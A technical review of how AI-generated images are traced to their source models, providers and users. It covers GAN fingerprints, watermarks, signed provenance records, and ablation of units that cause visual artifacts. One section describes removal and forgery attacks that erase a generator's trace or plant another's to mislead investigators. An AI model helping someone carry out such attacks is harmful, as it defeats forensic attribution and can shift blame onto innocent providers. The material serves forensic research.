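# Using the Internal Representations of Generative Models to Trace and Attribute Their Outputs

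## What it means to trace a generated image, and the parts of a generator

Tracing a generated image means working back from the picture to the program that made it, the company that ran the program, or the person who typed the request. Some of the evidence is in the picture itself, because image generators leave faint patterns in the pixels that differ from one generator to the next. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, called these patterns fingerprints, by analogy with the pattern that manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave in every photograph it takes. They left open how the fingerprint depends on the generator's architecture (the number and type of its layers) and on its weights (the numbers that training sets). An answer, they wrote, might help forensic analysts extract better fingerprints or help an attacker remove them. They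 also asked whether training the same architecture on different pictures always gives a distinct fingerprint, and whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, has a similar effect.

### How a generator makes an image

The generators that Marra and colleagues studied were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set and not from G. Training alternates between the two, adjusting D to label real and generated images correctly and G to make D fail. In symbols:

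min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over random inputs z. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, the discriminator is no longer used, and generating a new image takes only a fresh z and one pass through G.

They also worked out that, with unlimited capacity and enough training, this game would end with G reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly and D outputting ½ for every image. Such a generator would have no fingerprint, because its images would be statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the training distribution. Two such generators trained on the same data would also be indistinguishable from each other. Real generators can have fingerprints because their fixed architecture and finite training keep them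 from matching the distribution exactly.

G is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Most layers of an image generator are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across their input and produce a stack of grids of numbers, one per channel. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls each channel a unit. A unit's grid, called its feature map, records how strongly the unit responds at each place in the picture, usually at a coarser resolution than the picture. Some middle layers of the GANs studied in the paper have 512 units.

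Their notation helps us think about where a trace comes from. If r is all the feature maps that leave a chosen layer, then r = h(z) and x = f(r), where h is everything up to and including that layer and f is everything after it. Because r is the only input to f, anything visible or measurable in the image, such as a door, a smear or a fingerprint, either depends on something in r or arises in f. A researcher can ask which is true for each choice of layer.

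Diffusion models have since become the basis of many text-to-image systems. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how they moved from working directly on pixels to working on compressed versions of images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) presents the second design, which starts with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that developers train before the diffusion model. The encoder compresses an image into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 latent with a few channels at each position.

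A separate network learns to remove noise from latents. In training, the program adds random noise ε to the latent of a real image, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy latent z_t and the step number t. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², the squared gap between the true noise and the estimate. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise in the latent space and removes a little of it at each of many steps, while a text encoder supplies the prompt in numerical form. The decoder then converts the finished latent into an image in a single pass. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent system with the same basic design, in which a vision-language model encodes the prompt, a transformer removes the noise, and the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16.

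The parts of this design are interchangeable, which complicates tracing. Rombach and colleagues presented this as an advantage because an autoencoder can be trained once and used with many diffusion models, and developers have used it that way. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) notes that roughly ten of the 25 recent generators in the DRAGON benchmark share a single autoencoder. The decoder produces every pixel of the final image, so a trace that comes from the decoder alone would identify only the group of models that share it, not the specific model that made the image.

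Not every current generator uses latent diffusion. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image systems, lists OpenAI's GPT Image as autoregressive, which means it generates an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. It lists FLUX.1-dev under flow matching, a method related to diffusion that learns to turn random noise into images and needs fewer steps. It leaves Google's Gemini unclassified because Google has not published enough about the architecture. Without access to Gemini's layers, researchers outside Google cannot search them for the origin of a fingerprint.

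### Four questions about one picture

Suppose a newspaper receives a realistic picture of a burning warehouse. It was made by generator A, which a company called North runs as a paid service, and one of North's customers typed the prompt. The newspaper knows none of this and could ask four questions.

Tracing an image could mean determining whether it was generated at all, which researchers call detection. Detection requires cues that generated images share and photographs lack. Livne and colleagues observe that cues based on what an image shows and how it looks become less reliable as generators improve.

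Model attribution, the task of identifying which model made the picture, calls for different evidence. The investigator needs a trace, visible or not, that stays constant across everything A produces and differs from the traces other generators leave. The investigator also needs something to compare it with, usually a collection of images known to come from each candidate. There are a great many candidates, since according to Livne and colleagues, sharing platforms host hundreds of thousands of distinct checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, descended from a few dozen to a few hundred base models.

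Identifying the model does not always identify the provider. If North has never released A's weights, an image made by A probably came from North. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run A, so even a flawless identification of the model leaves North as one possible source among thousands. The newspaper then needs something that only North can add to a file, such as a hidden mark whose key North holds, or North's digital signature.

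The hardest thing to establish is which user made the request. A's architecture and weights are the same for every customer, so its fingerprint cannot distinguish one customer from another. Tracing the user requires either a mark that North varies by account or North's own logs. In *TraceMark-LDM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "detection watermark", which shows whether the provider's model made an image, from an "attribution watermark", which is unique to each user. (In work on fingerprints, "attribution" usually means naming the model.) They suggest that the provider also record the time and prompt of each request, since a customer may claim that someone else altered the image afterwards.

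According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, a successful check on an image can return the issuer of its signed record, the model that generated it and the time of generation. The check does not identify the user, and the guide tells developers not to infer an account or individual creator from the result.

### Three kinds of trace

A fingerprint is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its outputs without being designed to. Looking for one doesn't require the provider's cooperation.

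A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately places in an output so that a matching detector can find it later. It can carry a message, such as a code that identifies an account. Livne and colleagues note that most images in circulation have no watermark.

A signed record states a file's origin and edits, and has a digital signature that identifies the signer and reveals later tampering. The C2PA standard calls this record a manifest. It can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is metadata, separate from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it.

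OpenAI puts both a metadata manifest and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, on the images it generates. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the metadata carries more information, while the watermark can survive changes that destroy metadata. If an image has neither, that proves little about its origin, because someone may have removed the manifest and degraded the watermark, the image may be older than the marking system, or another company's model may have produced it.

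"Fingerprint" has a second meaning in policy documents. In its summary of the European Union's 2026 code of practice on marking AI content, IPTC, a standards body for the news media, lists "fingerprinting or logging" as an optional measure that requires a registry database. A provider using such a registry stores a record of its outputs and looks for a match later. The lookup doesn't use the pattern that a generator naturally leaves in its outputs.

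### Wrong answers, accidental and deliberate

The newspaper's investigator has a classifier trained on images from three generators, A, B and C. If the investigator knows that one of the three made the warehouse picture, the problem is closed-world (many papers write "closed-set"). In an open world, the picture might instead come from D, a generator released last week. A closed-world classifier can only output A, B or C, so it may assign D's picture to one of them. *Face-trace* (2026), a paper on synthetic faces, describes this error. An open-world system can also output "unknown" for pictures that match no candidate well enough. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) notes that labeling a picture "unknown" is much easier than identifying the new generator, because the system only has to determine that the picture came from none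 of the three.

The false positive rate is the share of images from outside a set of sources that a system assigns to one of those sources. If the investigator runs 1,000 pictures from D through the classifier and it attributes 20 of them to A, B or C, the rate is 2%. A stricter threshold lowers the rate, but the classifier then returns "unknown" for more of the pictures that A did make.

Watermarks involve the same trade-off, and when they are used to trace users, the chance of a false match grows with the number of users. A detector reads a string of bits from the picture and counts how many match the expected string. The number of matching bits required sets the false positive rate. To trace a user, North must compare the picture with every customer's string. Suppose North has a million customers, and an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any one customer's string.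 If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and each such match would wrongly identify a particular customer as the source. Luo and colleagues therefore say that the required number of matching bits generally has to rise with the number of users.

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) defines two ways of altering a picture to mislead a tracing system. F(x) is the source that the system names for an image x. In a removal attack, someone changes the warehouse picture x into a version x′ for which F(x′) is no longer A. In a forgery attack, the aim is F(x′) = B, with B chosen beforehand, so that suspicion falls on B's provider. In both attacks, the distance between the two versions must stay within a limit, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, to avoid spoiling the picture. Every successful forgery is therefore also a removal, but most removals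 would not count as forgeries. The terms also apply to other kinds of trace, such as watermarks. Erasing North's watermark is removal, and putting it on a photograph that North had nothing to do with is forgery.

How hard either attack is depends on what the attacker can see. White-box access means having the full internals of a system, and black-box access means having only its inputs and outputs, or less. Both terms are ambiguous unless the writer specifies who has access to which system. Livne and colleagues use them for the investigator's access to the generator. In their usage, a white-box method needs A's weights or its autoencoder, and a black-box method needs only the picture.

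Yao and Juarez use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe the attacker's access to the tracing system. Their white-box attacker has both the part that extracts the fingerprint and the classifier that identifies the source. They split black-box access into two levels. At the higher level, the attacker cannot see inside the system but knows the candidate sources, say A, B and C, and can obtain images from each. At the lower level, the attacker does not know the candidates and can only apply ordinary processing, such as compression or blurring, and hope that it damages the trace. This attacker cannot forge B's fingerprint because they have no images from B to imitate.

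The investigator's access to the generator and the attacker's access to the classifier can vary independently. If A's weights are public and the newspaper keeps its classifier secret, the investigator has white-box access to A, while the attacker has only black-box access to the classifier. If North keeps A closed and the newspaper publishes its classifier, the investigator has only black-box access to A, and the attacker has white-box access to the classifier. Yao and Juarez assume throughout that the attacker has no internal access to the generators. Marra and colleagues had in mind an attacker who understands how layers and weights give rise to the fingerprint. That attacker may have internal access, and when the weights are public, everyone does.

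## Finding and switching off the units that cause visible artifacts

Image generators sometimes produce a church with a hole in its wall or a face with a smear across the forehead. If the same few units are responsible each time, a researcher who has the generator's weights can look for those units and switch them off. Bau and colleagues developed a way to do this for Progressive GANs, which generate realistic faces, churches and rooms. They first worked out the method on ordinary objects such as trees and doors, whose presence a program can check, and then turned to defects.

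### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues asked how r, the feature maps output by a chosen layer, encodes the information that produces a tree in the generated image. In particular, they asked whether the tree depends almost entirely on a small set of units.

The first stage of their method, which they call dissection, compares each unit's feature map with a labelled map of the finished image. A separate segmentation network marks which pixels belong to each of 336 object classes, along with some parts and materials. Write s_c(x) for the pixels of image x that the network assigns to class c. The program enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image, written r_u↑, and keeps only the places where it exceeds a threshold t. The match between unit u and class c is their intersection over union, or IoU:

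IoU(u, c) = E|(r_u↑ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r_u↑ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

The numerator is the average number of pixels in both maps, and the denominator is the average number in at least one of them. If a unit is active over 300 pixels, trees cover 400, and the two areas share 200, the union is 500 pixels and the IoU is 0.4. The program uses other images to set the threshold t separately for each unit and class, choosing the level at which the thresholded map is most informative about the class.

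In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched edges, colours and materials.

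Bau and colleagues also asked people to name what each of 512 living-room units responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the labels shared a word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. The other five failed because people saw only the 20 images that activated a unit most, while dissection used 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in its top 20 images but responded mainly to ceilings in the larger sample.

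### From overlap to cause

A high IoU shows that a unit is active where trees are, but not that the unit produces them. For example, a unit might respond to the edge between foliage and sky while other units generate the foliage, and its map would still overlap with trees in every picture. Several units may also produce an object jointly.

The second stage therefore changes the units and looks at what happens to the picture. Let U be a set of units and P a set of positions in their feature maps. Ablation forces U to zero at P and leaves everything else in r as it was, which gives an image x_a = f(0, rest of r). Insertion forces the same units to a high value k and gives x_i = f(k, rest of r). For each class, k is the units' average activation at places where the class appears. The average causal effect of U on class c is the difference in how much of c the segmentation network then finds:

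δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

The average is over random inputs z and positions P. If trees cover 30% of the tested positions after insertion and 5% after ablation, the effect is 0.25. (Bau and colleagues also divide by how common the class normally is, to compare rare classes with frequent ones.) A unit that is active near trees but doesn't help produce them would have an effect close to zero, however high its IoU.

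Testing every set of units is impossible, because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. The program instead gives each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. It adjusts all the numbers together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps them small. The units with the largest numbers form the set.

Switching off a set of 20 units linked to people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects from a conference-room generator's images. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned chairs as a defining part of a conference room. Forcing 20 door units on at one position added a door in a suitable style if the position was on a building, but added no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers can therefore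 suppress or reshape what a unit contributes, so its effect also depends on the rest of the generator.

### Twenty units that spoil pictures

The segmentation network has no class for smears or broken textures, so Bau and colleagues looked for artifact units by eye. For each unit, they displayed the ten images from a sample of 1,000 that activated it most, and flagged the unit if those images had noticeable defects. In the ICLR 2019 version of their paper, they report that finding 20 artifact units among the 512 in one layer typically takes about ten minutes.

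This search is correlational and uses even fewer images per unit than the labelling exercise in which a ceiling unit was mislabelled as a sofa unit. The causal evidence comes from the next step, ablating all 20 units and comparing the results with the original images.

They measured the change with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a standard score for sets of generated images. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers that describe its content and texture. The program then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers for the real pictures and for the generated ones:

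FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means that the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. Ablating the 20 artifact units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Bau and colleagues also collected 20,000 judgments from online workers, who preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. When random units were ablated instead, workers preferred the altered image 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would give.

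Bau and colleagues calculated the FID figures from 10,000 generated images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units. The 16-point fall therefore applies to the images in which these units were most active, and the improvement in the generator's ordinary output could be much smaller. The choice of images also weakens the comparison with random units, because switching off a barely active unit changes little, and nothing in the selection ensured that the random units were active in these images. A stricter control would have switched off equally active units that nobody had flagged.

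A program also searched for artifact units without human judgment. For each unit, it generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated the unit most, and calculated their FID against real photographs. Most units scored well, but a few scored much worse. Of the 20 worst, 10 were among the 20 that people had picked. Ablating the automatically chosen units also repaired images, so some of the other 10 may be real artifact units that people missed. Others may simply respond to unusual images without artifacts, which also raise the FID.

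### Better ways of choosing the units

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that unit 134 in layer 6 of a church generator had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, yet the images that activated it looked natural. They also found that the GAN's own discriminator couldn't pick out defective images, because its scores for defective and normal images overlapped.

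Their alternative starts with labels for whole images. They sorted 2,000 generated images into normal and defective and trained a classifier to tell the two apart, with real photographs as a third class. A technique called Grad-CAM then highlights the region of an image that most influenced the classifier's decision, which gives a rough mask of the defect, L(x). The defective score of a unit is the average IoU between that mask and the places where the unit is most active, A_u(x), over the set X of defective images:

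DS(u) = (1/|X|) Σ |A_u(x) ∩ L(x)| / |A_u(x) ∪ L(x)|

This method is dissection with "defect" as the object class and the classifier in place of the segmentation network. As before, the score measures overlap, and only ablation can test whether a unit causes the defect.

The ablations showed that many units often produce the same artifact. Tousi and colleagues found clusters of units in one layer that all produced the same type of defect. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units did not remove one texture error, because some of the units that produced it were not among the 20. When the researchers hand-picked 15 units related to that error and ablated them, the error disappeared.

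Ablating more units catches more of each cluster, but it also damages the picture. In one church image, a stain in the corner shrank as the number of ablated units grew, while the trees and the building deteriorated. Tousi and colleagues therefore developed a gentler method, sequential correction, which weakens the suspect units across several early layers without forcing them to zero. They compared the methods on 1,000 defective images from each of three Progressive GANs:

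| FID (lower is better) | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unrepaired | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by defective score | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic method of Bau and colleagues made the faces worse, raising the FID from 36.16 to 44.37. Sequential correction did best in every case, closing about 94% of the gap between defective and normal images for churches, but only 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces.

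The repaired churches were statistically close to normal ones as measured by FID, but people still saw defects in nearly half of them. When people relabelled 500 repaired images from each generator, they called 54.5% of the churches, 53% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms normal. Most of the repaired images looked better than before, but some repairs also removed things that were not defects, such as the person's glasses in several face images with damaged backgrounds. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with defects.

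Other researchers in the same group looked for a sign of trouble that needs no labels. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, worked with neurons, meaning single positions in a unit's feature map. They noticed that neurons in defective regions were often active only for a narrow range of inputs z. To measure this, they change one coordinate of z at a time, in both directions, until the neuron's activation reaches zero or the search hits a limit. If the endpoints lie at distances p₊ > 0 and p₋ < 0, and the average slopes from the starting point to them are s₊ and s₋, the curvature along that coordinate is

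C = (s₊ − s₋) / (p₊ − p₋)

and the neuron's score is the average of C over all coordinates. An activation that peaks sharply at the current input gives a large negative value. Jeong and colleagues call this pattern local activation.

They tested the measure with a realism score, which rates a single image by how close its features are to those of real photographs. In every generator except the one for horses, six of the seven, images with high local activation had lower realism scores than images with low local activation. Weakening the 100 most locally activated units raised realism in five generators and lowered it in two, the Progressive GANs for bedrooms and churches.

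Jeong and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. When a neuron makes the discriminator more likely to label an image as generated, training weakens the neuron for that input, so the range of inputs that activate it shrinks. If training ends before that range shrinks to nothing, an occasional input still activates the neuron and spoils the image. They derive this for the original GAN design and describe the theoretical reason for the pattern as an open question.

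A simpler measure is how often a neuron is active. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, ran generators on 30,000 random inputs and recorded the share of inputs for which each neuron's activation was above zero. They called a neuron low-rate if its share was below a cutoff, which was 30% in their main experiments. In StyleGAN2, a later GAN, they switched off the low-rate neurons in three early layers and regenerated 1,300 defective faces, which lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6. Switching off a random 30% of the active neurons in the same layers raised the FID to 178.0.

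That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random selection includes frequently active neurons, and Choi and colleagues found that faces collapse when those are ablated. In the earliest layer, ablating random neurons gave a slightly better FID than ablating low-rate neurons (43.5 against 44.9), but ablating low-rate neurons was clearly better in the next two layers they tested.

Their other experiment helps explain why repair has a drawback. They generated 50,000 faces and compared the 2,000 with the most low-rate neurons active to the 2,000 with the fewest. The first group scored 0.76 and the second 0.91 on a measure of how many generated images resemble real ones. The first group scored 0.48 and the second 0.22 on a measure of how much of the variety in real photographs the images cover. The same neurons contribute to unusual pictures and to failed ones, so removing them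 makes the output cleaner but more uniform.

### Defects in diffusion models

This work is harder to apply to diffusion models. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) observed in *TIDE* that research on the internals of diffusion models lagged well behind research on GANs. A GAN computes each feature map once per image, whereas a diffusion model recomputes it at every denoising step, and a unit that matters early may do little later. Many recent diffusion models are also transformers. They divide the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, instead of using a stack of feature maps.

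Researchers now mostly study these models with sparse autoencoders. The idea behind them is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so that each unit takes part in several concepts and is hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. (It has nothing to do with the autoencoder that compresses images in latent diffusion.) If a is the list of activations at one position, it computes

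v = S(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂v + b₂

where S sets most entries of v to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction â is close to a, that is, so that ‖a − â‖² is small. Each entry of v is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction in which that feature moves the layer's activations. Researchers can look at the image patches that activate a feature most, much as Bau and colleagues did with units. They can also strengthen or suppress the feature during generation, which corresponds to insertion and ablation.

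The method in *SAeUron* (2025) is the closest parallel to switching off artifact units. It scores each feature in Stable Diffusion by its importance to an unwanted concept, then multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number during generation and leaves the others unchanged. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts. Huang and colleagues found features for object classes, meaning and three-dimensional structure in the diffusion transformer PixArt, and used features to edit images and transfer styles.

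Much of what a diffusion model's layer does at one generation step is predictable from the step before. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) subtracted the predictable part and trained the autoencoder on what remained across the whole series of steps. Each feature then tends to be tied to the moment when it takes effect. When they switched the prompt partway through generation, the features that changed most showed when the switch had happened. A method like this could in principle show when a smear appears, but Yeung and colleagues used it on prompt changes.

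Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *D-Scope* that being able to interpret a feature does not establish that it can control the image. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders and tried to make 1,000 specific changes, such as turning a dress red, by adding a single feature's direction within the chosen region. In the best configuration, single features achieved 86% of the gain from a direction calculated using the activations of matched "before" and "after" images. That figure is somewhat generous, because they tried several strengths for each case and counted the best.

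Interventions can also create defects. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) reports that strengthening a feature at every denoising step in the FLUX.1 model introduced noticeable artifacts, so the researchers intervened in only the first five of seven steps. Suppressing features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details.

These studies target objects, styles, attributes and unwanted concepts, and none isolates a feature that causes artifacts. Someone could adapt the defective score to sparse features by labelling defective images, measuring which features overlap with the damaged regions, and suppressing those features. Until someone does, the idea that diffusion models have artifact features is a plausible guess based on GANs.

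Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to repairing defects in diffusion models. In *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts*, they traced artifacts to particular moments in generation and places in the picture. At each step, the model calculates a score, the direction in which every pixel should change. In regions that end up defective, the score changes abruptly midway through generation, and the region then no longer develops together with its surroundings. Their program detects such regions and adds noise to them so that the model can regenerate them. It correctly identified whether images were defective 57% to 70% of the time, on test sets where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

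*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) is closer to the older work on units. It is by Lim, Lee and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the study of low-rate neurons. During the early denoising steps, their method, DUNE, compares each activation in a deep layer with a running average of its earlier values and dampens the 10% that differ most. On SDXL, the average score from a detector of anatomical errors such as extra fingers fell from 0.227 to 0.074, while the FID barely changed, from 18.86 to 18.75. Dampening the same number of activations at random made the FID worse, so the choice of activations matters. The benefit was much smaller on the transformer Hunyuan-DiT, where the error score fell from 0.294 to 0.283.

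DUNE is evidence that abnormal internal activity contributes to defects in diffusion models. But it doesn't provide a fixed list of units to switch off, such as the 20 identified in a GAN, because it selects activations anew for every image and step.

Abnormal activations do not always cause the artifacts, either. Some diffusion transformers have a few tokens with extremely large values. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that masking these tokens does not improve the images, but adding registers, which are spare tokens that belong to no patch of the picture, does. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), registers improved images even though the models had no such outliers.

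*DiffDoctor* (2025) describes a way to reduce defects without locating their cause, by retraining a diffusion model against a separate artifact detector. The result depends heavily on the detector. One that raised too many false alarms caused the model to produce blurred images.

### Knowing the cause of a defect and knowing the source of a picture

In GANs, ablation has identified causes of visible defects. Setting certain units to zero often removes a smear or a broken texture while leaving the rest of the image mostly intact. In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which generator had made the images and had its weights, and none tried to identify the source of an image of unknown origin.

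Attributing a picture to a generator takes more than finding units that cause its artifacts. Suppose the newspaper's picture of a burning warehouse has a smear in the smoke, and an investigator who has generator A's weights finds units in A that produce smears. This establishes that A could have made the picture. To attribute it to A, the investigator would also need to know that B and C do not produce similar smears, and nobody in this line of work compared generators for that purpose. A unit's number doesn't help, because unit 134 of one network has no counterpart in another, and the investigator has no record of the activations that produced the picture.

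There is some evidence that different generators produce similar visible defects. Tousi and colleagues trained a defect classifier on faces from a Progressive GAN and used it, without retraining, to guide repairs to faces from StyleGAN2. The FID of 100 defective images fell from 117.91 to 113.08. The improvement and the sample are both small, but the result suggests that the two generators' defects are similar enough for one classifier to recognise both. This similarity helps with repair but makes the defects less useful for identifying which generator produced an image.

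Many generated images have no visible defects. Tousi and colleagues labelled about 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms from their Progressive GANs as defective, and Choi and colleagues labelled 13% of their StyleGAN2 faces as defective. An attribution method that relied on visible artifacts would not work on the remaining images, and a generator's owner could reduce the number of defective images further by switching off the units that cause the artifacts. A fingerprint must therefore also be present in images without visible defects. These ablations did not test whether fingerprints and visible artifacts share a cause. Testing this would require switching off the units that cause artifacts in a generator and then checking whether an attribution system still correctly attributed its images to it.

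## Extracting a model's fingerprint from its images

Marra and colleagues searched for fingerprints with a method that forensic analysts already used to link photographs to cameras. The method relies on the constant pattern that flaws in a camera's sensor leave in its photographs. A generator has no sensor, but it passes every image through the same filters, which might also leave a constant pattern.

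### Averaging noise residuals

The method starts by removing the picture's content. A denoising filter f produces a smoothed copy of the image X_i, and subtracting that copy leaves the noise residual:

R_i = X_i − f(X_i)

Marra and colleagues assume that the residual is the sum of the fingerprint F, which is the same in every image from the generator, and a remainder W_i, which varies randomly from image to image:

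R_i = F + W_i

They estimate the fingerprint by averaging the residuals of N images:

F̂ = (1/N) Σ R_i = F + (1/N) Σ W_i

Averaging leaves F unchanged because every residual contains it, while the remainders partly cancel. If the remainders are independent, with mean zero and variance σ² at each pixel, their sum has variance Nσ² and their average has variance Nσ²/N² = σ²/N. Suppose that at some pixel the fingerprint adds 1 brightness level and the remainder typically varies by 10. The fingerprint is invisible in a single image, but after averaging 512 images the remainder's typical size is 10/√512, or about 0.44, less than half the size of the fingerprint.

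The energy of the estimate (its mean squared value) should therefore fall towards the energy of the true fingerprint, E∞, as

E(N) = E∞ + σ²/N

Marra and colleagues fitted the curve E∞ + E₀ × 2^(−N) to the energy of their estimates. Everywhere else in the paper, N is the number of images, but here it is probably the base-2 logarithm of that number, so 512 images means N = 9. Then 2^(−N) is one over the number of images, and the curve agrees with the derivation. The paper doesn't state this, but the image counts it illustrates (2, 8, 32, 128 and 512) are all powers of two. If N were the number of images, the second term would shrink to less than a billionth of E₀ by 32 images, far faster than averaging can reduce independent noise.

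To check whether an image came from a given generator, they correlate its residual with the generator's fingerprint:

corr(X, Y) = X̃ · Ỹ

Here X̃ is X after subtracting its mean and scaling it to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the two patterns value by value and summing the results. In the example above, a true match would score only about 0.1, because the remainder makes up most of a single residual. A pattern too faint to see can still identify a source because a 256 by 256 colour image contains 196,608 values, and two unrelated patterns of that length would typically score within about 0.002 of zero if the values were independent. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real margin is smaller.

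### How well the fingerprints identified GANs

The first test used a CycleGAN that turns oranges into apples in pictures and a Progressive GAN that generates images of kitchens. Images correlated clearly with their own generator's fingerprint and hardly at all with the other's. Marra and colleagues measured the separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair of image and fingerprint scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched pair. The AUC was 0.990 for the CycleGAN and 0.998 for the Progressive GAN, where guessing would give 0.5.

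They then compared 22 sources: nine CycleGANs, six Progressive GANs, five settings of StarGAN, and two Nikon cameras. For each source, they used 512 images to estimate the fingerprint and 488 for testing. They attributed each test image to the source with the closest fingerprint. The accuracy was 90.3%, and light JPEG compression of the generated images lowered it only to 90.1%.

Most of the confusion was between two StarGAN settings, one that makes a face male and one that makes it smile. All five StarGAN settings use the same weights, so an investigator who only wanted to identify the model would not count this as an error. More surprisingly, the method separated the three hair-colour settings almost perfectly. The residuals evidently depend on the generator's setting as well as its weights.

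Images also correlated weakly with the fingerprints of other models that had the same architecture. Even so, the method easily distinguished Progressive GANs trained on different subjects, such as bedrooms and churches. Some of that difference may come from the subjects themselves, because imperfect denoising leaves some of the picture's texture in the residual. Comparing networks trained on the same pictures would rule this out, but Marra and colleagues didn't include such a pair.

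### Noise that depends on brightness

In a camera, the fixed pattern is multiplicative, since an unusually sensitive pixel adds more to the image when more light falls on it. Marra and colleagues treated the generator's pattern as additive, meaning equally strong in light and dark areas. Klier and Baier (2026) tested this assumption in *Boon or Bane* on images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4. The rank correlation between noise and pixel brightness averaged about −0.5 for both the generated images and smartphone photographs, so darker areas generally had more noise, although there were many exceptions. Klier and Baier conclude that the noise has additive and multiplicative components, and that nothing suggests it is less multiplicative in generated images than in photographs.

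The effect on the averaging model depends on which part of the residual varies with brightness, and their test, which used the whole residual, doesn't settle this. If only the remainder W_i varies, the derivation still holds as long as W_i averages to zero, and the estimate is simply noisier at some pixels than at others. If the fingerprint varies too, a better model is

R_i = g(X_i)K + W_i

where K is a fixed pattern and g(X_i) is its strength at the image's brightness. The average then converges to ḡK, where ḡ is the mean strength at each position. This is still a stable pattern, but it mixes the generator's trace with the typical lighting of the sample, and it will match an unusually dark or bright picture less well. Camera analysts deal with this by multiplying the fingerprint by the test image's brightness before correlating, and Klier and Baier did the same.

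Changes in resolution caused much more trouble. Klier and Baier scored matches by peak-to-correlation energy, which compares the height of the correlation peak with the background. Analysts usually count a score above 60 as a match. When the test image had the same resolution as the images used to make the fingerprint, the median score was about 60,600 for Firefly and 549,000 for ChatGPT, even though each fingerprint came from only three images. When the test image came from the same model but had a different resolution, the medians fell to 32 and 34, no better than for smartphone photographs. An investigator therefore needs a separate fingerprint for every resolution a model offers.

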